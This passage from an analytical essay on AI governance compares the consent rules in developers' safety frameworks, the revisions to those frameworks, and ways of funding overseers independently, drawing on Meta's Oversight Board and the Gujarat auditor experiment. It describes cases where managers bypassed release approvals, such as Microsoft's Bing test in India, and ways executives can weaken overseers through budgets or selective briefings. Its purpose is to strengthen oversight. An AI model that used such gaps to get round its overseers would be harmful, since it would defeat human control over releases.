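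Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. A customer may want a new model early or may want it to be safe, so it is hard to guess how these ties would affect any one decision. The two directors can matter even if they never join the committee, because its authority comes from a resolution of the Foundation's board.

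Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the critics another argument when he testified at the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He had been asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, so he may only have meant that it runs no laboratory. Still, the description is odd, because the nonprofit's committee can halt the company's releases.

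There is a serious case for having some directors sit on both boards. The directors who served in 2023 had learned of ChatGPT only after its launch, and two entirely separate boards could be just as badly informed. Kolter's position is a sensible compromise, since he can attend the company's board meetings without sharing responsibility for its sales. The weakness is that he was the only director in that position for most of the year after the restructuring.

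OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026 it would add a second director who stays off the company's board. Delaware's version of the promise requires two such directors, and Christiano would count if he stays off that board. California's version refers to a "current" director of the nonprofit, which a strict reader could take to mean someone who was already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025. Even if he counts under both versions, three of the committee's five members sit on both boards, assuming the 2024 members still serve. Under ordinary majority voting, Kolter and Christiano would need at least one of those three to agree in order to hold back a release.

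## Consent rules in safety frameworks and partnership contracts

If OpenAI's releases go ahead by default, Kolter and Christiano need a third vote to hold one back. If the committee has to approve each release, supporters need three votes, and two opponents can block it whenever another member abstains or is away. Developers set these defaults in safety frameworks, which they publish, and in contracts with partners, which they mostly keep private.

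### Four strengths of rule

A rule can give an overseer one of four degrees of power over a release. Under a consent right, the release waits until the overseer agrees. Under a timed veto, the release goes ahead unless the overseer objects before a deadline. Under a consultation right, the company must hear the overseer's opinion but need not follow it. Under a notice right, the company only has to tell the overseer beforehand.

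Suppose a developer sends its test results to a five-member committee two weeks before a planned launch. Two members want to release the model, two want to hold it back, and the fifth is ill. Because a motion fails on a tie, the committee can pass neither a motion to release the model nor one to hold it back.

| Rule | The committee splits two to two | The committee never meets |
|---|---|---|
| Consent right | The release waits. | The release waits. |
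| Ten-day veto | The release goes ahead after ten days. | The release goes ahead after ten days. |
| Consultation right | The release goes ahead once the company has heard both sides. | It depends on whether asking for an opinion counts as consulting. |
| Notice right | The release goes ahead on schedule. | The release goes ahead on schedule. |

The members hold the same opinions in every row, so any difference in the result comes from the rule. Of the four rules, a consent right is the safest when a model is dangerous, but it also lets a deadlocked or half-empty committee block a harmless model. That is a drawback for a body like Anthropic's trust, which had only three of its five members for part of 2026.

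A time limit on the overseers' veto prevents indefinite delay but gives the company a reason to submit its evidence late or incomplete. The review period should therefore start only when the overseers have the full test results, and pause while they wait for answers to their questions.

### Who approves a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a true but narrow consent right. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only if a comparison with other developers' models plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The policy does not specify who decides whether the comparison played that role. The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who would otherwise make that decision to go ahead, interprets the policy where judgement is needed, and so probably also decides whether the board and the trust get a vote. Sharma asks who makes sure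 that Anthropic has the required approvals before it proceeds.

Approval also comes after release, because the board and the trust approve a periodic report on models already in use. Anthropic can launch a model between reports, though it must publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already assessed. A strict reader could argue that the company needs approval before it "moves forward" at all. But the policy does not specify what would happen to a model that customers were already using if the trust refused to approve the report on it.

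OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks even a right to be consulted, because the leadership can decide without it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety and Security Committee only "provides oversight". Its stronger powers come from the board and from OpenAI's commitments to two attorneys general.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has the strictest default of the three. The most dangerous models need a governance body's approval before general release, so the launch waits if that body is divided or gives no decision. However, the company decides which of its internal bodies gives that approval.

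Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 leaves the decision to a leadership team, which can approve a model, ask for more tests or require further protection. xAI's framework of August 2025 relies on "risk owners" among its staff. Neither framework gives anyone outside the company a vote.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | An internal governance body |
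| If the reviewing body is silent | The release goes ahead, unless the board and trust must approve the report | The release goes ahead | The release waits |
| Who may grant exceptions | Nobody named; the company reports notable deviations, usually in its next Risk Report | The leadership, which can reject the advisory group's recommendation | Nobody named |
| Whether rivals' conduct can loosen the requirement | Yes | Yes, on stated conditions | Yes |
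| Who may change the text | The board, after consulting the trust | The leadership, after the advisory group's recommendation | Nobody named |

### How rivals' conduct changes the requirement

OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards in response to a rival are sensible, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. Google DeepMind's wording is looser. In February 2025 the company warned that its adoption of the protocols in its safety framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

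Anthropic promises to delay developing and deploying models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections match theirs.

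Neither promise covers what is probably the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Since OpenAI may also be close to automating AI research, Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that it is ahead. One careless competitor would also release Anthropic from its promise to match the careful ones.

Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and it can pause at any time. But an overseer who wanted a pause in one of those cases could not cite a rule requiring it.

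### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, limited development and deployment based on a model's risk level, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk score, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 revision replaced this with the High and Critical thresholds and a requirement for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's staff had also set the old scores, so the earlier rule was not independent of management. But a director can more easily check whether a model scored "medium" than decide whether its safeguards are sufficient.

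Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the same revision stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI planned to handle it through its usage rules instead. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. It also extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models that could speed up AI research.

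Anthropic has revised its policy more often and explained the changes in more detail. In October 2024 it decided against having its board approve safety tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often. In March 2025 it added new capability thresholds, but dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level of danger by the time it had models at the current level.

The short revision of 14 May 2025 excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model, from the attackers that Anthropic's next security standard had to withstand. Anthropic first applied that standard to a model eight days later. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risks the standard was meant to address. That may be right, but Anthropic should expect people to doubt its reasons for narrowing the requirement so soon before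 having to meet it.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. The original version included a promise to pause, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre for AI governance. The new version separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic said it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. The new version also introduced the Risk Reports and a published roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments".

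Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. The trustees therefore had a right to be consulted on ending the pause commitment but could not block it. Anthropic's published list of changes includes reasons for each revision but no votes or objections.

Two months later, Anthropic's April revision gave the trust more power. It let the trustees demand an outside review of a Risk Report, required their consent to the choice of reviewers, and entitled them to regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026). Not all revisions have therefore favoured management. In July, however, Anthropic reduced the number of staff who must receive a completely unredacted report from all employees with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people. It explained that the company was growing and some of the information was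 extremely sensitive.

The July revision also changed the definition of the threshold for automated AI research, on which several of the policy's obligations depend. A company can weaken a requirement by changing the definition that triggers it. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if one year brings two years' normal progress for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year multiplies a model's effective scale by nine, a year of doubled progress multiplies it by 81.

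Under the July wording, the threshold is not met if the overall pace of progress stays constant or slows, even if AI tools make it much faster than it would be without them. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it had found hard to define.

Anthropic was already close to the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which read the unredacted version, calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97. In the illustration, that would mean a 76-fold increase instead of an 81-fold one. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the revision took effect, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

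On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models. This is good evidence that the July wording was not a way of avoiding the threshold for long. But the company made the determination itself. It also said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not reached the threshold, so it is unclear which model-specific duties now apply.

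### The Deployment Safety Board

Under their partnership, Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review OpenAI's most capable new models for major risks and approve them before either company released them. Microsoft could put OpenAI's models into its own products, so a consent rule that bound only OpenAI would have let Microsoft release them without the board's approval.

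In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The joint board had not approved the test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode publicly in 2024 and said that after the board found out, it did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used OpenAI's models. It later confirmed that small tests had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

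According to the journalist Keach Hagey, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missed approval from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting of about six hours, during which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reported that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. When Helen Toner asked for proof, it turned out the joint board had approved only one.

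A later dispute was over whether a model needed approval at all. Altman reportedly told Mira Murati that OpenAI's lawyers thought GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, didn't need a review. When she checked, the company's top lawyer said he had given no such advice.

On paper, the joint board had the strongest of the four kinds of rule, and GPT-4 should have stayed out of Bing if the board disagreed or made no decision. But Microsoft already had the model, and its staff could start a test without anyone recording an approval first. The rule also needed a clear definition of a release, because a product team can easily decide that a small trial in one country doesn't count as one, even though members of the public are using the model.

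A technical lock would have helped, such as one that kept a new model out of Microsoft's products until the joint board had recorded its approval. A penalty would also have helped. Sharma recommends that when managers bypass a safeguard, the company should promptly inform the responsible board committee, correct the failure and impose clear consequences. There is no public sign that anyone at Microsoft or OpenAI faced consequences over the test in India.

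The current status of the Deployment Safety Board is unclear. The two companies did not mention it when they summarised their new partnership agreement in October 2025, and neither appears to have announced that the board had ended. It has had no visible part in the disputes over OpenAI's releases in 2026.

### Rules that management can rewrite

One objection to these rules is that they bind nobody if the people they restrain can rewrite them. It applies most to OpenAI's framework, because the same leadership decides on releases and on changes to the text. Anthropic's managers need their board's approval for a change, which is a real obstacle, but the chief executive sits on that board and the trust only has a right to be consulted. Anthropic promises to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance warning.

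Developers reply that a rigid rule soon becomes obsolete, and they have good examples. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, which led its teams to test often instead of improving the tests. When one round finished three days late, Anthropic reported the breach and said the extra time had produced better results. It then lengthened the interval to six months. If OpenAI had been unable to rewrite its framework in August 2026, it would have been left with safeguards written for weaker models.

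This is a good argument for letting somebody change the rules, but not for letting management loosen them without an overseer's consent. A developer could let its executives tighten a requirement immediately but require the trust's or safety committee's agreement and a month's public notice before they loosen one. It could also ban loosening while a model that the change would affect is close to release. Such a rule would have delayed Anthropic's security revision of May 2025 or required the company to meet the stricter standard first. The rule would be difficult to apply because many revisions tighten some requirements and loosen others, as Anthropic's of March 2025 did, and someone would have to decide how to classify them.

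The other reply is that publishing a commitment makes it harder to abandon. Recruitment might be one reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. By the same logic, a company that publicly abandons a promise should lose recruits to its competitors. According to GovAI, published frameworks have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

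So far, there is only weak evidence that retreating from a safety commitment hurts a developer. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment in February 2026 and drew public criticism, but by May investors valued it at $965 billion. Some of those investors may have liked the change. Anthropic may have lost recruits or staff over it, but outsiders can't count them. Because Anthropic published the old and new texts, critics could compare them line by line, which nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI could do with the rules of their joint board.

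Some of the newest restraints are outside the safety frameworks. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 30 November 2026) reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, and that the wait might grow longer. Amodei hopes to formalise such steps over time. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current. Until the company writes the wait into that policy, its executives can presumably shorten or end it without the board vote required to change the policy.

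## Paying overseers from money that executives do not control

Executives who cannot rewrite a safety rule may still control the budget of the people who apply it. A committee that has to approve a release needs staff to read the test results, and an outside evaluator needs computing power to repeat the tests. If the executives pay for both, they can weaken the committee's consent right by cutting the funding. They may not have to threaten a cut, because overseers who know that next year's budget depends on the chief executive have a reason to object less often.

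Ring-fenced funding removes that reason. It must protect both the amount and the timing of payments, because a delay can do as much harm as a cut. An evaluator whose computing budget arrives in March cannot test a model before the company releases it in February.

### Who can cut each kind of funding

| Source of money | Who can cut it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly company budget | The executives, or the board | At the next budget, and often sooner |
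| Multi-year trust | Nobody, once the company has paid; the company decides whether to pay again | When the money runs low |
| Endowment | Nobody at the company, though a fall in the markets has the same effect | At any time |
| Industry levy | Whoever sets the rate | At the next review of the rate |
| Public money | The government and the legislature | In most cases, every year |
| Philanthropy | The donor | At the end of each grant |

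DeepMind Health's reviewers depended on a yearly company budget, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group still does. A company can cut such a budget without giving a reason, or as part of wider cuts, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the overseers' conclusions influenced the decision.

In a multi-year trust, the company gives trustees several years' funding, and the trustees use it to pay the overseers. The arrangement protects overseers less as the money runs down. With four years' funding left, they can ignore a hint from management, but in the final year they are asking the company for more money and are nearly as dependent on it as they would be with a yearly budget.

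An endowment is a much larger sum that trustees invest, paying the overseers from the returns. The company never has to decide again whether to fund them, but their funding then depends on the markets, which is a problem mainly if the endowment consists of the company's own shares.

Under an industry levy, every developer pays into a common fund, either by law or by contract. No single company can punish the overseers by withholding its share, although all the companies can lobby for a lower rate. If the levy is a percentage of sales, the overseers' income grows when models sell well. Legislators could avoid this by fixing the total and dividing it among developers according to market share. For example, a developer with 40 percent of the industry's sales would pay $20 million of a $50 million levy. If a delayed launch reduced its share to 35 percent, it would pay $17.5 million, its rivals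 would pay the rest, and the overseers would still receive $50 million.

Publicly funded overseers don't depend on AI companies for money, but they are still exposed to political pressure. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that the Trump administration reorganised the AI Safety Institute, which the US government had created to evaluate AI systems, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Industry sources described it to the New York Times as "sidelined". The Federal Reserve has more secure funding because it funds itself. Caputo suggests that without such protection, a president might use the Federal Reserve to stimulate the economy before every election.

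Donors to an overseer are independent of AI developers only if the donors' wealth comes from elsewhere. The shares that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away were worth about $112 billion in total at the offer price, based on Lichtenberg's estimate of their holdings. If part of that money goes to groups that evaluate AI models, some of their funding will depend on the value of a company they evaluate.

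### The price of five years and of permanence

A budget of $50 million a year would pay for about 90 overseers at the salary OpenAI offered for a head of preparedness, or for fewer overseers and a lot of computing.

To guarantee the team's budget of $50 million a year for five years, a company would pay $250 million into a trust. This figure ignores interest and inflation, which partly cancel out. If costs rise by 3 percent a year and the trust earns nothing, the five years cost about $265 million.

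A permanent endowment costs five times as much. To spend $50 million a year by drawing 4 percent of the fund, the trustees need $1.25 billion. The fund keeps its buying power only if its investments earn about 4 percent a year after inflation. If it loses a fifth of its value, it falls to $1 billion and a 4 percent draw supplies only $40 million. The trustees can soften the cut by basing the draw on the fund's average value over several years.

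An endowment of $1.25 billion is about nine days' revenue for a developer with sales of $50 billion a year. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep $117 billion from its listing and the private sale alongside it, and roughly 1 percent of that could have endowed a team of this size. A young company could not have afforded this, but the largest developers now can. They are more likely to object to permanently giving up control over the money.

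The company could get most of the protection for less money by paying $250 million into a trust at the start and $50 million every year after that, so that the overseers always have five years' funding. If management stopped paying after an unwelcome decision, the overseers could keep working for another five years. With an ordinary five-year trust, which is not topped up, the company could wait for the money to run out.

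### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has tried the multi-year trust on a larger scale than any AI developer. Its Oversight Board decides whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts, and advises the company on its content policies. The board does not decide whether Meta releases AI models. Restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, so the board has rarely faced the kind of decision that would cost an AI developer hundreds of millions of dollars.

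Meta created the Oversight Board Trust in October 2019, using the same Delaware law on purpose trusts that Anthropic later used. The trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023) sets out how it works. The trust owns a company that runs the board, and the trustees fund that company. Meta cannot revoke the trust, and it gives up its interest in whatever it pays in. Only the individual trustees can amend the agreement, and they need the consent of both Meta and a professional trust company that serves as a further trustee.

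The agreement protects the money Meta has paid, but it does not require Meta or anyone else to add more, except under the clauses on liability and on the trust company's financial reports.

When Meta made its second large payment, the Oversight Board stressed that the trustees could spend the money only on the board and its operation. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* covers the later history. Board co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the newest money would also go into the irrevocable trust.

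| Year | What Meta paid or promised |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million, announced when it set up the trust |
| 2022 | A further $150 million |
| 2024 | At least $30 million a year for three years |
| 2026 | Additional money to keep the board running through 2028 |

The change from large advance payments to yearly ones left the board more exposed to funding cuts. According to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, Meta cut the board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members that it might stop paying altogether after 2028. The board's staff were expecting another round of layoffs. The cut is compatible with the 2024 promise if Meta had been paying more than the $30 million minimum.

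The board has shown some independence from Meta. When the company changed its fact-checking in 2025, the board publicly criticised the move and urged Meta to consider its "potential adverse effects". The board has also had some influence. In 2024 Meta agreed to change how it labels AI-generated content, in line with the board's opinion.

The evidence that Meta cut the money because of the board's criticism is weak. Meta promised the additional funding after the board had criticised it. Platformer's sources attributed the cuts to changed priorities and pressure on budgets, at a time when Meta was moving safety work from people to automated systems and saving money to build AI infrastructure. Overseers at an AI developer could lose funding for similar reasons, even if the company did not object to their criticism, because their budget would compete with spending on computing every year.

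The trust gave the board several years in which Meta could not take back its money, and in some of those years the board publicly disagreed with Meta. But the trust was far too small to serve as an endowment. If the trustees had invested the first $280 million and spent 4 percent a year, the board would have received $11.2 million annually, little more than a third of the $30 million minimum that Meta later promised. Providing $30 million a year at that rate would have required a $750 million endowment.

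Secure funding would also not have given the board cases to review. Carozza wrote that Meta had renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases, but Platformer's sources said such referrals had slowed in recent months. The amended agreement lets the trust serve "one or more online platforms", and one possibility under discussion was a new body that would do similar work for other technology companies. If several companies paid for it, no single one could close it by withdrawing. But those companies would have to volunteer for outside scrutiny, and they would probably expect terms they found comfortable.

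### Anthropic's trustees and its Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic describes its trustees as "financially disinterested", but when it announced a new trustee in January, it did not say whether trustees are paid (Anthropic, 2026).

A trustee who receives a fixed fee can still be financially disinterested, because the fee does not grow when a launch succeeds. The fee could create a different problem if the company could reduce or stop it. Anthropic cannot end a trustee's fee by refusing to renew the appointment, because the trustees vote on appointments. The trust agreement determines whether Anthropic could change the amount, but loops noted that the agreement was still not public in October 2026. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how much trustees are paid, who sets the amount and who can change it.

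The trust's working budget matters more than the trustees' pay, because five part-time trustees can do little without staff, lawyers and technical advice. Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees can ask Anthropic for any resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain purposes, such as avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense that far exceeds the benefit to the trust. In principle, this is better than a budget that management can set as it likes, because the company needs a reason to refuse.

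Trustees can act faster with their own money than when management can dispute their expenses. Suppose they want to spend $5 million on an outside examination of a model due out in three weeks. If management calls the cost unreasonable, the company may release the model before they settle the dispute. With even $10 million in a separate account, the trustees could hire the examiners the same day.

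Anthropic has set aside a far larger amount for another purpose. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a Public Benefit Fund in October, with 5 percent of the company's shares, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups, such as workers whose jobs AI makes less secure. The Business Journal's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) lists the fund's purposes as support for nonprofits, communities and research into AI's economic impact, not paying overseers.

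The fund received 846.8 million shares, according to Lichtenberg. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price and about $75 billion at the $88.91 close that Zinner reports for 20 November. Less than 2 percent of those shares would permanently endow the $50 million team.

As it stands, however, the fund would be a poor source of money for overseers. Anthropic wholly owns it, so it is not separate from the company. It also holds Anthropic shares, and its value grows faster than the company's. If Anthropic's value rose by half above the baseline and the board added the full 2 percent, the fund would own 7 percent of a company worth 1.5 times as much, and its holding would be worth 2.1 times its original value. This growth benefits future grant recipients, but it means overseers paid from the fund would gain from every successful launch, even if none of them owned shares.

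### The OpenAI Foundation's shares

The OpenAI Foundation already has this problem, because most of its wealth is its stake of around one-quarter in the company it oversees.

If OpenAI is worth $500 billion, a round figure for illustration, the Foundation's stake is worth $125 billion. If the committee delayed a model and investors marked OpenAI down by 1 percent, the Foundation would lose $1.25 billion. That would be enough to fund the permanent endowment, or to run the $50 million-a-year team for 25 years.

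The Foundation's directors do not own any of this money, so they would not become poorer. In safety decisions they must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, presumably including the Foundation's own. But the Foundation uses its wealth for charitable grants, and a director could sincerely believe that having $1.25 billion less for a cause such as medical research would harm the mission. The rule on stockholders does not clearly exclude that argument. The argument would be easier to resist if at least the committee's budget did not depend on the share price.

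The Foundation could arrange this without giving up control, which does not depend on the size of its stake. If its agreements with other investors allow, it could sell 1 percent of its holding and put the proceeds in a trust that invests in government bonds and unrelated companies. The committee could then hire its own technical staff without relying on the company's promise to supply resources. Enforcing that promise would require directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board, to insist on spending the company's money.

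Caputo wanted his proposed fund for OpenAI's safety teams to be independent of the company's growth, so that staff could stand up to the chief executive without fearing for their jobs. Neither the Foundation's stake nor Anthropic's fund meets that condition, because both consist mainly of company shares.

### Evaluators who take computing instead of fees

Outside evaluators can avoid owning shares more easily than they can do without computing power. METR, a nonprofit, receives computing credits from the AI developers it works with, as Hatheway notes. Credits let an evaluator use a developer's models or machines without paying. They cannot enrich anyone at the evaluator, so they are less of a temptation than a fee. But the developer can stop offering credits for the next project, and an evaluator that has planned its research around them would have to do less research.

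As far as outsiders can tell, receiving credits has not made METR timid. METR said that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold for automated AI research, which an evaluator worried about getting more credits might not have said.

An evaluator can also refuse all payment from developers, including credits. It then has to raise money for salaries and computing from donors or governments, and it would still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

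Hatheway wants a network of research institutes at universities or nonprofits, with their own computing and stable funding, that would test models before and after release and publish the results. Governments and philanthropists would pay for it, partly by redirecting existing subsidies for technology companies. Hatheway argues that several sources of money would reduce the influence of each. A levy has the same advantage over a single company's budget. It would be difficult to do this at scale, because the institutes would have to compete with developers for computing power and researchers. Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

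Developers could fund evaluators without choosing them if each developer paid into a common pool and an independent administrator assigned evaluators to models. An evaluator could then criticise one developer without losing its income. Economists have tested this arrangement with factories, but nobody has tried it with AI developers.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on paying inspectors independently of the firms they inspect comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's high court ordered factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured the factories' emissions three times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

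As safeguards, the court had barred audit firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to revoke a dishonest auditor's licence. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when proper measurements would often have cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them in the new system. The rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

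- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

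Near the end of the second year, the researchers also rechecked factories under the old system, so they could compare the auditors' reports with rechecked readings in both groups. Under the old system, about 56 percent of the rechecked readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported about 85 percent as legal, falsely clearing about 29 readings in every hundred. For fine particles from boilers, auditors reported only 7 percent of readings above the limit, while the rechecks found 59 percent. A suspicious number of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

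The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once. They used the same people, equipment and training in each, but reported more honestly, and recorded more violations, at the factories where the central pool paid them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from better auditors volunteering for the new system.

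The factories also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories in the old system. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. These factories had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The size of the average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reason to believe those readings were genuine.

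The experiment does not show that payment alone reduced false reports or pollution, because the factories in the new system got all the changes together and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the changes would work without the others. If a central pool paid the auditors but factories still chose them, a factory could still choose a lenient one. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money and still write false reports.

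Auditors in the new system reported markedly higher pollution from the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Under the old system, auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked also became more accurate. These patterns suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy mattered, but neither comes from random assignment, so other explanations remain possible. The experiment provides no similar evidence about the central pool itself.

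Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of credit rating agencies that is more directly about who pays. Two agencies rated the same companies, but one took its fees from the companies and the other from investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency had more business at stake. This evidence is weaker because nobody assigned the agencies at random.

An AI developer could copy much of the Gujarat system. A central pool could pay the evaluators, someone other than the developer could assign them, and a second evaluator could repeat a fifth of the tests. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction by requiring the trust's approval for its choice of external reviewers. But few evaluators can test frontier models, so random assignment would offer less protection than it did in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms were available. Rechecking a model would also be harder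 than measuring the smoke from the same boiler ten days later, because two competent evaluators may disagree about whether the model's safeguards are good enough, and no instrument can settle the matter.

The factories also cleaned up because the regulator could punish them. An honest report on an AI model would have the same effect only if someone could stop the release and was willing to do so.

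### The case against guaranteed money

Executives can fairly object that people with guaranteed money have less reason to work hard, spend carefully or answer quickly. A safety team with $50 million a year might demand one more test before every launch, because it loses nothing from the delay. If the team hired badly or pursued unlikely dangers, the company could do little to correct these faults, and an endowment would make them permanent.

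Caputo takes seriously the related objection that American law has been moving against independent agencies, partly on the ground that they obstruct an elected executive. He replies that a president is supposed to serve the public and answers to voters, while a company's search for profit can conflict with the public good even when its executives mean well. Insulating overseers from executives is therefore easier to justify in a company than in a democracy.

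That protects their independence but does not make them competent. The Gujarat experiment offers a more practical answer. Factories could not cut the auditors' pay, but the auditors were still accountable because engineering colleges could expose bad work and a bonus rewarded accuracy. A developer could likewise guarantee its overseers' total budget while outside experts reviewed a sample of their decisions to clear models or hold them back. The experts would have to review both kinds of decision, because a bonus for finding dangers would encourage false alarms, just as the factories' money had encouraged auditors to report that all was well when it was not.

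Secure funding also need not protect an overseer who neglects the work. That overseer could lose the position, and the same budget would pass to a successor. But the executives whose releases the overseer judges must not be the ones who decide on the removal.

The worry about permanence is harder to answer, because AI developers change so quickly that a body well suited to their work in 2026 may be useless ten years later. An endowment would keep it going regardless, and its staff would have good reason to find it a new purpose. The trust that always holds five years' money therefore seems a better choice, at least until one of these bodies has proved useful. The company could still close the body, but it would have to announce the decision and then remain under oversight for five more years. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, by contrast, learned in 2026 that their money might end after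 2028, and they had to negotiate over their future while Meta was already cutting their budget.

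## What overseers are told, and by whom

Overseers with a secure budget and a consent right can still approve a dangerous model if executives control what information reaches them. Suppose a developer's staff test a model for twenty dangerous abilities and find serious problems with two. The executives' briefing could give only the average score, or it could arrive the evening before the launch with the two bad results on page 60. Every statement in it would be true, but overseers who relied on it would probably agree to the release.

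A board can learn about a model in five main ways.

| Channel | Who chooses what the board learns | How management can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive briefings | The executives | By leaving things out or sending them late |
| Staff who report to the board | The board, which can ask for anything | By restricting their access to files |
| Internal audit | The auditors, under a plan the board approves | By restricting access, or by controlling the auditors' pay and careers |
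| Outside assessors | The assessors, within the access the company allows | By narrowing the access or redacting the report |
| Employees who raise concerns | The employees, unless somebody filters their reports | By dismissing or intimidating them |

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee depends heavily on briefings from company leaders. Its members can ask for more data, but only if they know that something is missing. Zico Kolter testified that such requests have delayed launches.

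### What OpenAI's former directors say they were not told

Helen Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that nobody had told OpenAI's board about ChatGPT before its launch in November 2022, and that the directors learned of it on Twitter. She also said Sam Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information on several occasions about the company's few formal safety processes.

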